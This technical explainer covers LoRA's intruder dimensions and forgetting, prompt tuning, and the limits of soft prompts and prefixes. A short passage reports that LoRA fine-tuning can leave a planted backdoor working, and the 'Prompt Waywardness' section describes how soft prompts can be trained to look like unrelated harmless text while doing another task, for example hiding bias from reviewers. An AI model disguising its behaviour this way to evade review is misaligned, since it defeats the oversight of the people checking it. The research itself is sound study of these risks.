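W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension's contribution. The table gives some of the results. Forgetting is how much fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining-like text. QQP tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing, and MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems.

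| Model and task | Rank | λ | Change in task score | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.7 | −0.6% | −11.0% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MetaMath | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Moderately shrinking the intruders removed much of the forgetting with almost no loss of the new skill, which suggests they are stronger than the task requires. When the researchers instead shrank an old singular vector of similar strength as a control, forgetting rose. Together, these results are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. However, the MNLI row at λ = 0.1 and the last row show that intruders also carry part of the new skill, especially at low rank, where a module has few other directions to hold it.

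Intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning creates almost none and usually forgets more than LoRA after a single task. Intruder dimensions explain differences in forgetting among LoRA models better than they explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The ranking of the methods changed when models were trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA module into the weights after each one and starting a new module for the next. Before each test they retrained only that task's small output layer, so the scores reflect what the rest of the network had kept. LoRA and full fine-tuning were level after the first task. After that, LoRA at every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task had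 added its own intruders to those already in the weights. *VeFA* hints at the same accumulation, since the three tasks with the most intruders were those for which training had started from a model already tuned on MNLI. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate module for each task instead of combining them.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the claim that LoRA forgets less. It fine-tuned GPT-2 with both methods at a range of learning rates, using the optimizer from pretraining. When each method used the rate at which it learned best, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as the 2024 study had found. But lowering the rate in full fine-tuning also reduces both learning and forgetting, and for every LoRA model tested, some fully fine-tuned model learned more and forgot less. This result comes from one small, old model, and applying it requires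 searching for the right rate. Still, it means that part of LoRA's reputation for forgetting less came from comparing the methods at a single setting each.

### A threshold for intruders

In the 16-dimensional example, an update of strength 2 created an intruder. An update of strength 0.01 wouldn't, because the strongest singular vector of the sum would still have a cosine of 0.99 with the old strongest axis. The cosine falls below 0.5 at a strength of about 0.07. This is far less than the largest old singular value, 1.0, because the old values are so close together that a small update mixes their directions. If they were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0, the gaps would be nine times as wide and the update would need to be nine times as strong, about 0.6.

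Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for this point in real weight matrices. It uses only the singular values σ_i of the pretrained matrix, so a developer can compute it before training anything. For a square matrix, define

φ(z) = average over i of z / (z² − σ_i²)

and evaluate it at a point z₀ slightly above the largest singular value. The critical strength is

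θ = 1 / φ(z₀)

Old singular values close to the top make φ large and the threshold low, as in the example. A matrix that isn't square needs a correction for its shape. A module's own strength is the largest singular value of (α/r)BA, written σ₁. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the module would have to grow, or could shrink, to sit exactly at the threshold:

s* = θ / σ₁

An s* of 2 means that doubling the module creates an intruder in that layer, while an s* of 0.5 means the module has already passed the threshold.

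The derivation assumes that the update points in directions unrelated to the old singular vectors. It also requires choosing a distance, because φ becomes infinite at the largest singular value and z₀ must be set slightly above it. When Xie and Alanwar varied this distance by a factor of 300, the threshold in a typical layer of the ordinary language models changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, which is tolerable for a rough prediction.

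They set pass marks in advance and tested the formula on 18 modules for seven base models, including two that aren't standard GPT-style transformers and one, Mamba, that has no attention. For each layer, they multiplied the trained module by 25 different factors and noted the first factor at which an intruder appeared, for a total of 9,840 layer scans. Averaged over the modules, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers, above the pass mark of 70%.

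That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the layers of one module tend to have similar thresholds. Guessing the module's median for every layer succeeds 83% of the time, although nobody can know the median without running the scans. On the harder test of ranking the layers correctly, the formula's correlation with the measurements was 0.66. A cruder rule from Shuttleworth and colleagues, which puts the threshold at the largest singular value, ranked them slightly better, at 0.72, but came within a factor of two in only 71% of layers. When Xie and Alanwar averaged two definitions of the top of the spectrum, one of which ignores isolated large values, the formula improved, coming within a factor of two in 98% of layers. They chose this version after seeing their own results, but it then did just as well on six modules that other people had trained.

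Intruders appeared in trained modules at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. One reason is that training doesn't choose directions at random. Another is that a module of rank r contains r separate directions, any of which may cross the threshold first.

Crossing the threshold affected the whole model. Xie and Alanwar increased the strength of 16 modules and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles. The strength at which perplexity began to rise correlated at 0.86 with the module's median threshold. One Llama module took perplexity from 7.2 at its trained strength to 13.7 when doubled and to more than 15,000 when doubled again. They then applied updates of equal total size to different layers of Mistral 7B. Updating layers expected to be past the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while updating layers expected to be below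 it raised perplexity only to 39. Mistral 7B is unusually fragile, since the ratio between the two cases was only about 1.5 on Qwen and Llama.

Mistral was fragile because its thresholds were low compared with what ordinary training produces. When both models were trained with the same recipe at rank 256, 91% of Mistral's layers contained intruders, while OLMo-2 had none. Xie and Alanwar then lowered α in each of Mistral's layers so that the trained module would end at 70% of the threshold. Forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity on the Wikipedia text, fell 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, and performance on the new task improved slightly.

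Lowering α equally in every layer reduced forgetting about as much as adjusting it layer by layer, and halving the learning rate reduced it even further, to 1.12. The formula is more useful for identifying which models need weaker training. For Qwen, the adjustment it gave was close to zero, and the standard recipe caused a rise of only 0.35.

It also explains why intruders are missing in full fine-tuning. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on the same data, the change to a matrix spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions. The strongest new direction typically had less than a hundredth of the strength needed to cross the threshold. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into at most r directions, so each is stronger.

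### How equal scores hide different side effects

A task score tests a weight matrix only on the inputs that the task produces, and many different changes to the matrix have the same effect on those inputs. Suppose a task uses only inputs along the direction (1, 0). An update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) maps (1, 0) to itself, and so does an update with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0), so both get the same score. But on the input (0, 1), the first update adds nothing and the second adds (5, 0). Real tasks use many more directions, but they still leave most of a model's behaviour untested.

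Both sides of the dispute can be right because they measured different things. Thinking Machines Lab compared how quickly and how well the two methods learn the new task, and found them equivalent given enough capacity and a suitable learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models that scored the same on the new task, and found that they differed on text and tasks outside its training data. Neither method is consistently better there. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after one task at a moderate learning rate, but more after training at a high rate or merging a series of modules.

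Forgetting can be useful when a model contains a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on an ordinary task tends to overwrite a backdoor along with other old associations, while LoRA often leaves it working. A developer who adapts a downloaded model with LoRA can therefore match the accuracy of full fine-tuning but keep a backdoor that full fine-tuning might have erased.

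## How a learned soft prompt steers a frozen model

Prompt tuning changes a model's input, unlike LoRA, which changes the arithmetic inside the model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, developed the method at Google on T5, a family of language models with 77 million to 11 billion weights. T5 has two stacks of transformer layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer.

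### Training the input instead of the weights

T5 looks up a vector for each of the n tokens in a text and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix X_e. Each row has e numbers, and in the largest T5 e is 4,096. Prompt tuning adds a second matrix, P_e, with p rows of the same width, and places it above the first:

[P_e; X_e]

The encoder processes all p + n rows as if p extra tokens came before the text. Training adjusts P_e to make the correct answer more probable.

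The training program passes the gradient of the loss back through the frozen decoder and encoder. The gradient at the input has one row for each row of the combined matrix. The program uses the first p rows to update P_e and ignores the rows that belong to the text.

For example, suppose a frozen model averages its input vectors and takes the dot product of the average with a fixed vector w = (2, 4). The text is one token with the vector (1, 0), and the soft prompt is one vector that starts at (0, 0). The average is (0.5, 0), so the output is 1. If the correct output is 6 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the output is 1 − 6 = −5. The prompt vector makes up half of the average, so its gradient is −5 × w/2 = (−5, −10). One step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the prompt vector to (1, 2). The average is now (1, 1) and the output is 6, although neither w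 nor the token's vector has changed.

A written prompt also puts vectors in front of the text, but each must be a row of the embedding matrix. Gradient descent can't move in small steps from one word to another, so people or search programs have to try different wordings. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, so gradient descent can train them on a whole labelled dataset, whereas a written prompt can hold only as many examples as fit in the input.

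Prefix-tuning sets trained vectors at every layer, and these are the same for every input, whereas prompt tuning sets them only at the first layer. In T5's encoder, every position can attend to every other, so later layers recompute the vectors at the prompt positions using the text. In a model where positions attend only to earlier ones, the text can't change the vectors of a prompt placed before it. For each task, prefix-tuning trains parameters equal to 0.1 to 1% of the model's weights, while prompt tuning trains less than 0.01% in models with over a billion weights.

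A soft prompt of five vectors for the largest T5 has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers. Full fine-tuning trains about 11 billion for each task, more than 500,000 times as many. At four bytes per number, the prompt takes up about 82 kB and a full copy of the model about 42 GiB.

### Results on SuperGLUE

Lester and colleagues tested the method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They trained a separate prompt of 100 vectors for each task and compared the results with full fine-tuning on each task separately and on all eight together.

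Prompt tuning did clearly worse than full fine-tuning in small models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched even the model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. It also beat written prompts by a wide margin. A T5 model of 783 million weights with a soft prompt scored higher than GPT-3, which is more than 220 times as large. However, GPT-3 had only a few examples of each task in its input, while the soft prompts were trained on full training sets, the largest with about 100,000 examples.

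Results on GPT-3 suggest that larger models don't close the gap between soft prompts and full fine-tuning on every task. Hu and colleagues found that trained input vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on the sentence task MNLI but fell far behind on the database task WikiSQL, even though GPT-3 is sixteen times as large as the largest T5. Most SuperGLUE tasks are more like MNLI than WikiSQL.

The details of the prompt also mattered less in larger models. Most T5 models needed more than one vector to do well, and gained little beyond 20, but the largest did well with a single vector. Lester and colleagues compared three ways of initializing the prompt: random numbers, the vectors of common words, and the vectors of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". Starting from the answers worked best in the smaller models, but the choice made no difference in the largest.

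### Why the original T5 was hard to steer

The T5 models in these experiments had first received extra training to correct a problem left by their original pretraining. That pretraining used a task called span corruption, in which the model fills gaps in text. For example, the training program might remove "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" and put a numbered marker in each gap. The correct output is the missing words, with a marker before each group. T5 therefore never saw complete natural text as input, and every output it learned to produce began with a marker.

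Full fine-tuning easily overwrites this habit, but a soft prompt can't change the decoder's weights. With the original T5, only two of the five model sizes worked well. On many tasks the three middle sizes never learned to give a valid answer and scored zero, usually because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Adding a marker to the start of the target answers barely helped.

Lester and colleagues instead trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original pretraining. This changed all the weights, but they had to do it only once and could then use the same base model for every task. Prompt tuning then worked reliably at all five model sizes.

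### New domains and groups of prompts

Because the base model stays frozen, a soft prompt might be less likely than full fine-tuning to pick up quirks of its training data. To test this, Lester and colleagues applied both methods to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested the resulting models on other question sets without further training. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

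| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical papers | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on four of the six new datasets, and by an average of 2.0 points over all six, but without TextbookQA it was 0.1 points behind on average. A second test used two tasks in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. A prompt trained on pairs of questions reached 76.3% accuracy on pairs of news sentences, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. With training on the news pairs and testing on the question pairs, the difference was only 0.5 points. Soft prompts sometimes transfer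 much better than full fine-tuning, but these experiments don't show that they usually do.

Small modules also let one model combine several solutions to a task with little extra storage. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts per SuperGLUE task on the largest T5 and took a majority vote. The average score was 90.5 for a single prompt, 91.0 for the best prompt on each task and 91.3 for the vote. Five fully fine-tuned models would need about 210 GiB, whereas the five prompts add about 8 MB to one shared model. The model can process five copies of a question in one batch, each with a different prompt, though this still takes about five times the computation of a single answer.

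### Reading a soft prompt

A soft prompt has no text, but one can look up the tokens closest to each of its vectors. Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest a trained vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on a question set with many science questions often had vectors close to "science" and "technology". But the nearest tokens didn't read as an instruction when put in sequence.

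The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can also be entirely misleading. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1), and a reader translates each trained vector into the token with the higher dot product. Infinitely many vectors translate to each token. For example, (1, 0), (5, 4) and (0, −3) all become "good", but they can have very different effects on the layers above.

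Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, used this freedom to train soft prompts that did one task while their nearest words described something else. They added a term to the loss:

task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text

With γ = 0.01, they trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. The 62 chosen texts were random sentences and instructions for unrelated tasks. On four of the tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt. With one prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better. On one task, the loss of accuracy shrank from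 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, so disguising a prompt as unrelated text may be easier in larger models.

This makes a soft prompt harder to review than a written instruction. A model may not follow a written instruction as intended, but a reviewer can see what it asks for and question a suspicious line. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers the words nearest to it, which look harmless. If the prompt disadvantages a minority group, customers will notice only if their tests cover that group. A soft prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests has the same problem, since nobody can read it to find out what else it does.

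*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes training soft prompts to be readable by rewarding those whose nearest words form fluent text, on the grounds that readability doesn't arise by itself. But fluent text can describe the wrong task, as the disguised prompts show.

Another approach is to train a model to translate soft prompts into text. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for hundreds of tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a copy of the model to turn each prompt into a description of its task. When used as written prompts on new tasks, the descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for an earlier method. Correct descriptions written by people scored only a little higher than 32%.

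The translator's errors matter more to a reviewer than its average performance. Given a soft prompt for grading the sentiment of film reviews, it fluently described a different task, sorting social media posts into invitations, reposts and information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that the translator learned to describe the task but not how the prompt solves it. In the hiring example, a reviewer might learn only that the prompt ranks applicants, even from a correct translation.

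### Prompt tuning and LoRA since 2025

Recent comparisons on language models favour LoRA, but by very different margins. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 27 datasets with Llama 3 8B. LoRA averaged 80.1, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix-tuning 45.9. A plain average of the published scores gives about 57 for the base model with no module, so the trained prompts generally made the model worse. A likely reason is the learning rate, which was 0.00005 for every method. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3 for soft prompts, 6,000 times as much. The benchmark is good evidence that prompt tuning needs more careful setup than LoRA, which did well at the shared rate, but we can learn little from it about how well a properly tuned soft prompt would do.

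In *LoRA-PAR* (2025) the gap was much smaller. After two passes over a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA2-7B solved 31.9% with LoRA, 30.0% with prefix-tuning and 26.3% with prompt tuning. It had solved 13.3% before training.

Prompt tuning can still outperform LoRA when data is scarce. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) adapted an image model to screen for mild cognitive impairment, using a small dataset with uneven classes. With three trained vectors, 1,152 numbers in all, the model detected more of the affected people than it did with either of two LoRA modules, each of which had at least 60 times as many trained numbers. The larger LoRA module performed worst and its results varied most between runs, which suggests that the extra capacity made training less stable.

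Soft prompts also take more compute to run than their size suggests. A prompt of 100 vectors adds 100 positions to every request, whereas a merged LoRA module adds no computation. In their comparison of methods, Lialin and colleagues found that prompt tuning required an unexpectedly large amount of compute.

In practice, LoRA has almost entirely displaced prompt tuning. Of 20,834 published model descriptions that named exactly one small-module method, 98.4% named LoRA, according to Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as "standard" and both prompt tuning and prefix-tuning as "niche". Accuracy may not be the only reason. Hugging Face notes that LoRA's popularity may be self-reinforcing, since it has the most tutorials and the best software support. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can load LoRA modules but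 no other kind.

In its guide *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, Hugging Face advises developers to try a written prompt first. If the model can already do the task, they can save tokens by training a soft prompt to replace a long written one. If it can't, Hugging Face recommends methods such as LoRA that change the model's layers.

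## What soft prompts and prefixes cannot change

Hugging Face's advice to use soft prompts for tasks the model can already do, and LoRA for the rest, fits a result about attention. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that trained vectors placed before the content can't change how an attention layer divides its attention among the content's tokens. The researchers concluded that such vectors can elicit skills learned in pretraining but may not be able to teach new ones. Later proofs, including one by the same researchers, show that this conclusion is only partly right.

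The result concerns prefix-tuning, which sets trained vectors at every layer, but it also limits prompt tuning. In a model where each position attends only to earlier ones, any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, which consists of the vectors the model computes at the prompt's positions in each layer. So if no prefix can produce some behaviour, no soft prompt or written prompt can either.

### One attention layer

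Take one position in the content, and write e_j for the exponential of its attention score for content position j. Its attention weights are then

A_j = e_j / Σe

The output t is the average of the values v_j under these weights. Now put one trained vector s in front of the content. It has its own number e₀ and its own value v₀ = W_V s, and its share of the attention is

a = e₀ / (e₀ + Σe)

Each content weight keeps its old numerator e_j but now has the larger denominator e₀ + Σe, so it equals (1 − a)A_j. The new output is

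t′ = (1 − a)t + a v₀

The prefix scales down the old output and adds a × v₀. The vector v₀ is the same for every input, so the input's content affects only the multiplier a in the added term.

Suppose two content positions have e₁ = 3 and e₂ = 2, so their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix vector with e₀ = 5 takes half of the attention and reduces those weights to 0.3 and 0.2, which are still in the ratio 3 to 2. If the values at the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output without the prefix is (0.6, 0.4). If the prefix has value v₀ = (4, 0), the output becomes 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2.3, 0.2). The output changes a lot, but the first position still gets more attention than the second. Full fine-tuning can reverse the ratio by changing the query and key matrices so that e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 3. No choice of prefix vector can do that, because e₁ and e₂ don't depend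 on it.

A longer prefix adds a weighted sum of several fixed vectors instead of one, and the weights can vary with the input, which in principle gives the prefix more freedom. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way regardless of the input. They suggest that each prefix vector has two conflicting roles, since it must attract attention through its key and supply a useful direction through its value.

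In the formula, a larger *a* also gives the prefix more influence but leaves less of the content in the output. *Prefix-Tuning+* (2025) reports experiments in which this trade-off explains why prefix-tuning does poorly on modern language models.

### Sorting in the other direction

To see whether the limit matters in training, Petrov and colleagues built a transformer with one layer and one attention head. They trained it on random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order. It learned to sort 91% of new sequences without a mistake. They then tried to teach it to sort in descending order, with ten runs per method.

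| Training | Ascending | Descending |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 91% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning on descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Prefix-tuning on descending order | 0% | 0% |

The attention patterns explain why the prefix failed to make the model sort in descending order. This task requires the model to attend to the largest digits first, but the pretrained model attends mostly to the smallest digits in the input when it writes the first digit of its answer. With the prefix, it still attended to the zeros first. Full fine-tuning reversed the pattern, but this destroyed the model's ability to sort in ascending order.

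Prefixes did much better when pretraining had covered the task. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four attention heads on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model got each one right only about a quarter of the time. A single-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

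The attention heads had specialized: one attended first to large digits, another to small ones, and two to the digits in order. The model therefore already computed what each task needed, and the prefix only had to select among the results. Without a prefix, the attention layer's output at the last input position did not indicate which task would follow. Each task's prefix added a vector that shifted the outputs into a separate cluster, and the MLP after the attention layer can use that shift to select an answer.

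Prefixes could also combine skills. With a trained prefix of 12 vectors, a 40-layer model pretrained on the same four tasks could sort digits in ascending order and add one to each with 93% accuracy, although pretraining had never combined the two operations. But a prefix of the same length reached only 1% accuracy on the double histogram task, in which the model replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. None of the pretraining tasks required finding and counting equal digits, as this one does.

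In a four-layer model with the same pretraining, a rank-one LoRA module reached 92% on double histogram, while a prefix with exactly as many trained numbers scored 0%. So the task isn't hard for a transformer, and the prefix didn't fail because it had too few trained values. The LoRA module was attached only to the MLP layers, so it left every query and key matrix unchanged. Evidently, a method can teach a multi-layer model a new skill without changing the attention matrices, provided it can change what later layers receive. A prefix also changes what later layers receive, so the one-layer proof doesn't fully explain why it failed here.

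### Beyond the first layer

The vector that a prefix adds in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input, where it can change the ratios between content tokens. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write μ for the added vector, t_i and t_j for the first layer's original outputs at two positions, and H for the second layer's query and key matrices multiplied together. The second layer's score for how much position i attends to position j, before softmax, is proportional to

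a_i a_j μᵀHμ + (1 − a_i) a_j t_iᵀHμ + a_i (1 − a_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) t_iᵀHt_j

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with μᵀHt_j is new and depends on the content at position j, so a prefix in the first layer can make the second layer attend more to, for example, every large digit. But this preference is the same at every position i, up to a scale factor. The only term in which the contents of both positions interact still uses the old matrix H, which full fine-tuning can replace.

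Real models have MLP layers between their attention layers, which turn a simple shift into more complicated changes, and these changes build up over dozens of layers. Petrov and colleagues suspect that prefixes remain much less expressive than full fine-tuning in such models, but they didn't prove it, and their experiments used toy problems.

The argument also doesn't always extend from prefixes to soft prompts. It requires the vectors at the prompt's positions to be independent of the content, but they depend on it in T5's encoder and when the trained vectors come after the content.

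### Transformers that a prompt can fully control

Other proofs seem to show the opposite, that a prompt can make a frozen transformer do anything. The simplest is also in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. If a model receives one token and answers with one token, from a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V to the power V possible mappings from inputs to answers. A written prompt of one token can select at most V of them, but the paper constructs a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of them. For V = 3, the vector (2/3, 3/3, 1/3) makes the model answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1. The vector is a lookup table, and the frozen weights contain a procedure for reading the entry that matches the input. Changing the vector can therefore change the mapping while the attention pattern stays the same.

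Varying a single prompt vector can also draw more completions from a trained model than trying every token in its vocabulary. LLaMA-7B gives 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. By varying one trained vector instead, the researchers found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and their search was not exhaustive.

A few months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, extended this from lookup tables to continuous functions. They constructed one attention head that can approximate any continuous function f on a sphere, to any accuracy, if it has the right prefix. Each prefix vector holds a point p_k on the sphere and the value f(p_k) that the function takes there. For an input x on the sphere, the head computes

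output(x) = Σ exp(λ x·p_k) f(p_k) / Σ exp(λ x·p_k)

This is an average of the stored values that gives the most weight to points near x. With λ = 10, a point equal to x has about 22,000 times the weight of a point at right angles to it. More points and a larger λ give a closer fit. The extended proof, for functions of whole sequences of T tokens, uses T + 2 attention layers, which first compress the sequence into one number and then compute each output from it.

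The construction is consistent with the formula for one attention layer. Its frozen weights make the content's attention to itself almost zero, so a is close to 1 and the term (1 − a)t almost vanishes. This leaves a mixture of prefix values that depends on the input. With one prefix position, the added vector is the same for every input, but with thousands of positions, attention can select a different one for each input. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) explains that the proof depends on how the input attends to the prompt and does not involve attention across the input. He had set out to show that prompting has a fundamental limit, but writes that he eventually proved himself wrong.

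### What universality costs

These proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Pretraining may not produce them, and the 2024 paper calls its construction for sequences highly unlikely to arise from real data. The paper's bound on prefix length is also very large. For a sphere of dimension m and a permitted error ε, it grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8, the smallest case covered, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by a number with 114 digits. Shorter prefixes may be enough, since nobody has shown that the bound is tight.

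*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025) proves universality for a transformer with just one head and one attention layer, but its construction requires an even longer prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) that memorizing two pairs of two-token sequences with this construction requires a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰.

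Meyer and colleagues also proved limits that hold for any transformer, whatever its weights. The number of unrelated input-output pairs that a model can reliably memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the prompt's vectors stay below some fixed size, that number also has a maximum, however long the prompt is.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) makes it harder to dismiss universality as a product of special weights. It proves that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can almost always be prompted to approximate any target function that doesn't change too abruptly. Solving a set of linear equations gives the soft prompt. The required prompt length depends heavily on the number of dimensions in which the input varies. For the smoothest functions considered, ignoring logarithmic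 factors, reducing the error bound tenfold takes a prompt about 32 times as long in one dimension and a million times as long in ten.

The input in this proof is a single token, so there is no ratio between content tokens that the prompt would need to change. The proof therefore does not contradict the sorting result, but it does show that a long enough soft prompt can make a network that has learned nothing compute a new function.

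### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Making a soft prompt longer doesn't always help. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that for a one-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, there is a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The two inputs differ but end in the same token, and the model must give a different output at that token for each input.

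This follows from the attention formula. The query at the last token is the same in both examples, so attention to the prompt gives the same average value p in both, however many vectors the prompt has. The prompt can only move each output straight towards p. Ignoring the MLP, suppose one output has to move right, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the other up, from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Then p would have to be directly to the right of (0, 0) and directly above (0, 1), which is impossible.

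Wang and colleagues trained prompts of increasing length on three such datasets. Beyond a certain length, extra vectors no longer reduced the error. Fine-tuning the MLP or adding a rank-two LoRA module to it reduced the error almost to zero. This worked because the MLP receives different vectors in the two examples and can learn to treat them differently.

They also compared how many trained numbers each method needs. If each vector has d entries, some datasets of n examples require a prompt of at least n vectors, or nd numbers. LoRA can memorize n examples with a number of weights proportional to nd. Both counts grow at the same rate, so the comparison shows only that prompt tuning may need more trained numbers, not that LoRA is more efficient.

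Wang and colleagues have a weaker result for deeper models. If every layer changes its input gently enough, two different inputs can never produce exactly the same output, so no prompt can teach the model a task that requires them to. Whether this condition holds depends partly on the magnitude of the prompt's vectors, and it can fail as they grow. When they trained a soft prompt on LLaMA 7B, the magnitude of its vectors kept increasing until the loss levelled off.

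### Predicting coin flips

Experiments at Google DeepMind found a limit that has nothing to do with attention patterns. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor for this task is known exactly. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of

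(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The researchers then adapted the networks to a single coin that favours one side with a probability of 0.8. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, which no written prompt of six flips could do. If the coin lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of one head and five tails makes the ideal predictor start at 2/8 under the formula, or 25%, and its estimate still shifts too much with each new flip. The trained vectors can act as much stronger evidence than six real flips.

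The next task used two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance, and each sequence came from one of them, chosen at random. Now no prompt was optimal, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer reached the optimum.

After six heads in ten flips, the best predictor for this task assigns a high probability to the 80% coin and gives heads a probability of 76%. The pretrained predictor gives 7/12, or 58%. After four heads in ten, the right answer is 24% and the pretrained predictor gives 42%. A prompt that acts like extra heads improves the first prediction and worsens the second. A balanced prompt moves both towards 50%, further from the right answers. Evidence about a coin can concentrate the predictor's distribution around one value, but it can't restrict the distribution to exactly two values.

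Genewein and colleagues found the same failure in an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention layers, so the limit must come from what the network learned in pretraining. Their theory covers only prompts made of real coin flips, so a soft prompt could in principle reprogram the network in some other way, though none did in these experiments.

Soft prompts also worked surprisingly well on transformers with random weights. Their predictions were close to optimal for coins of any bias and fairly good on the two-coin task, but got worse quickly once a sequence ran past the 50 flips used for tuning. LoRA was also very effective on the untrained transformers. Soft prompts did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM.

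### Limits of written prompts

A written prompt has further limits because it can use only the vectors in the embedding matrix. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length exists that works well enough for a whole set of questions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even for a single question and answer.

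A prompt much shorter than the answers hardly improves a model's performance on a task that the model can't do without it. The prompt's influence fades as the answer grows, because its tokens make up a smaller share of what the model attends to. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so most answers have no prompt of their own. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, for example, there are 10³⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 10³⁰⁰ answers of a hundred.

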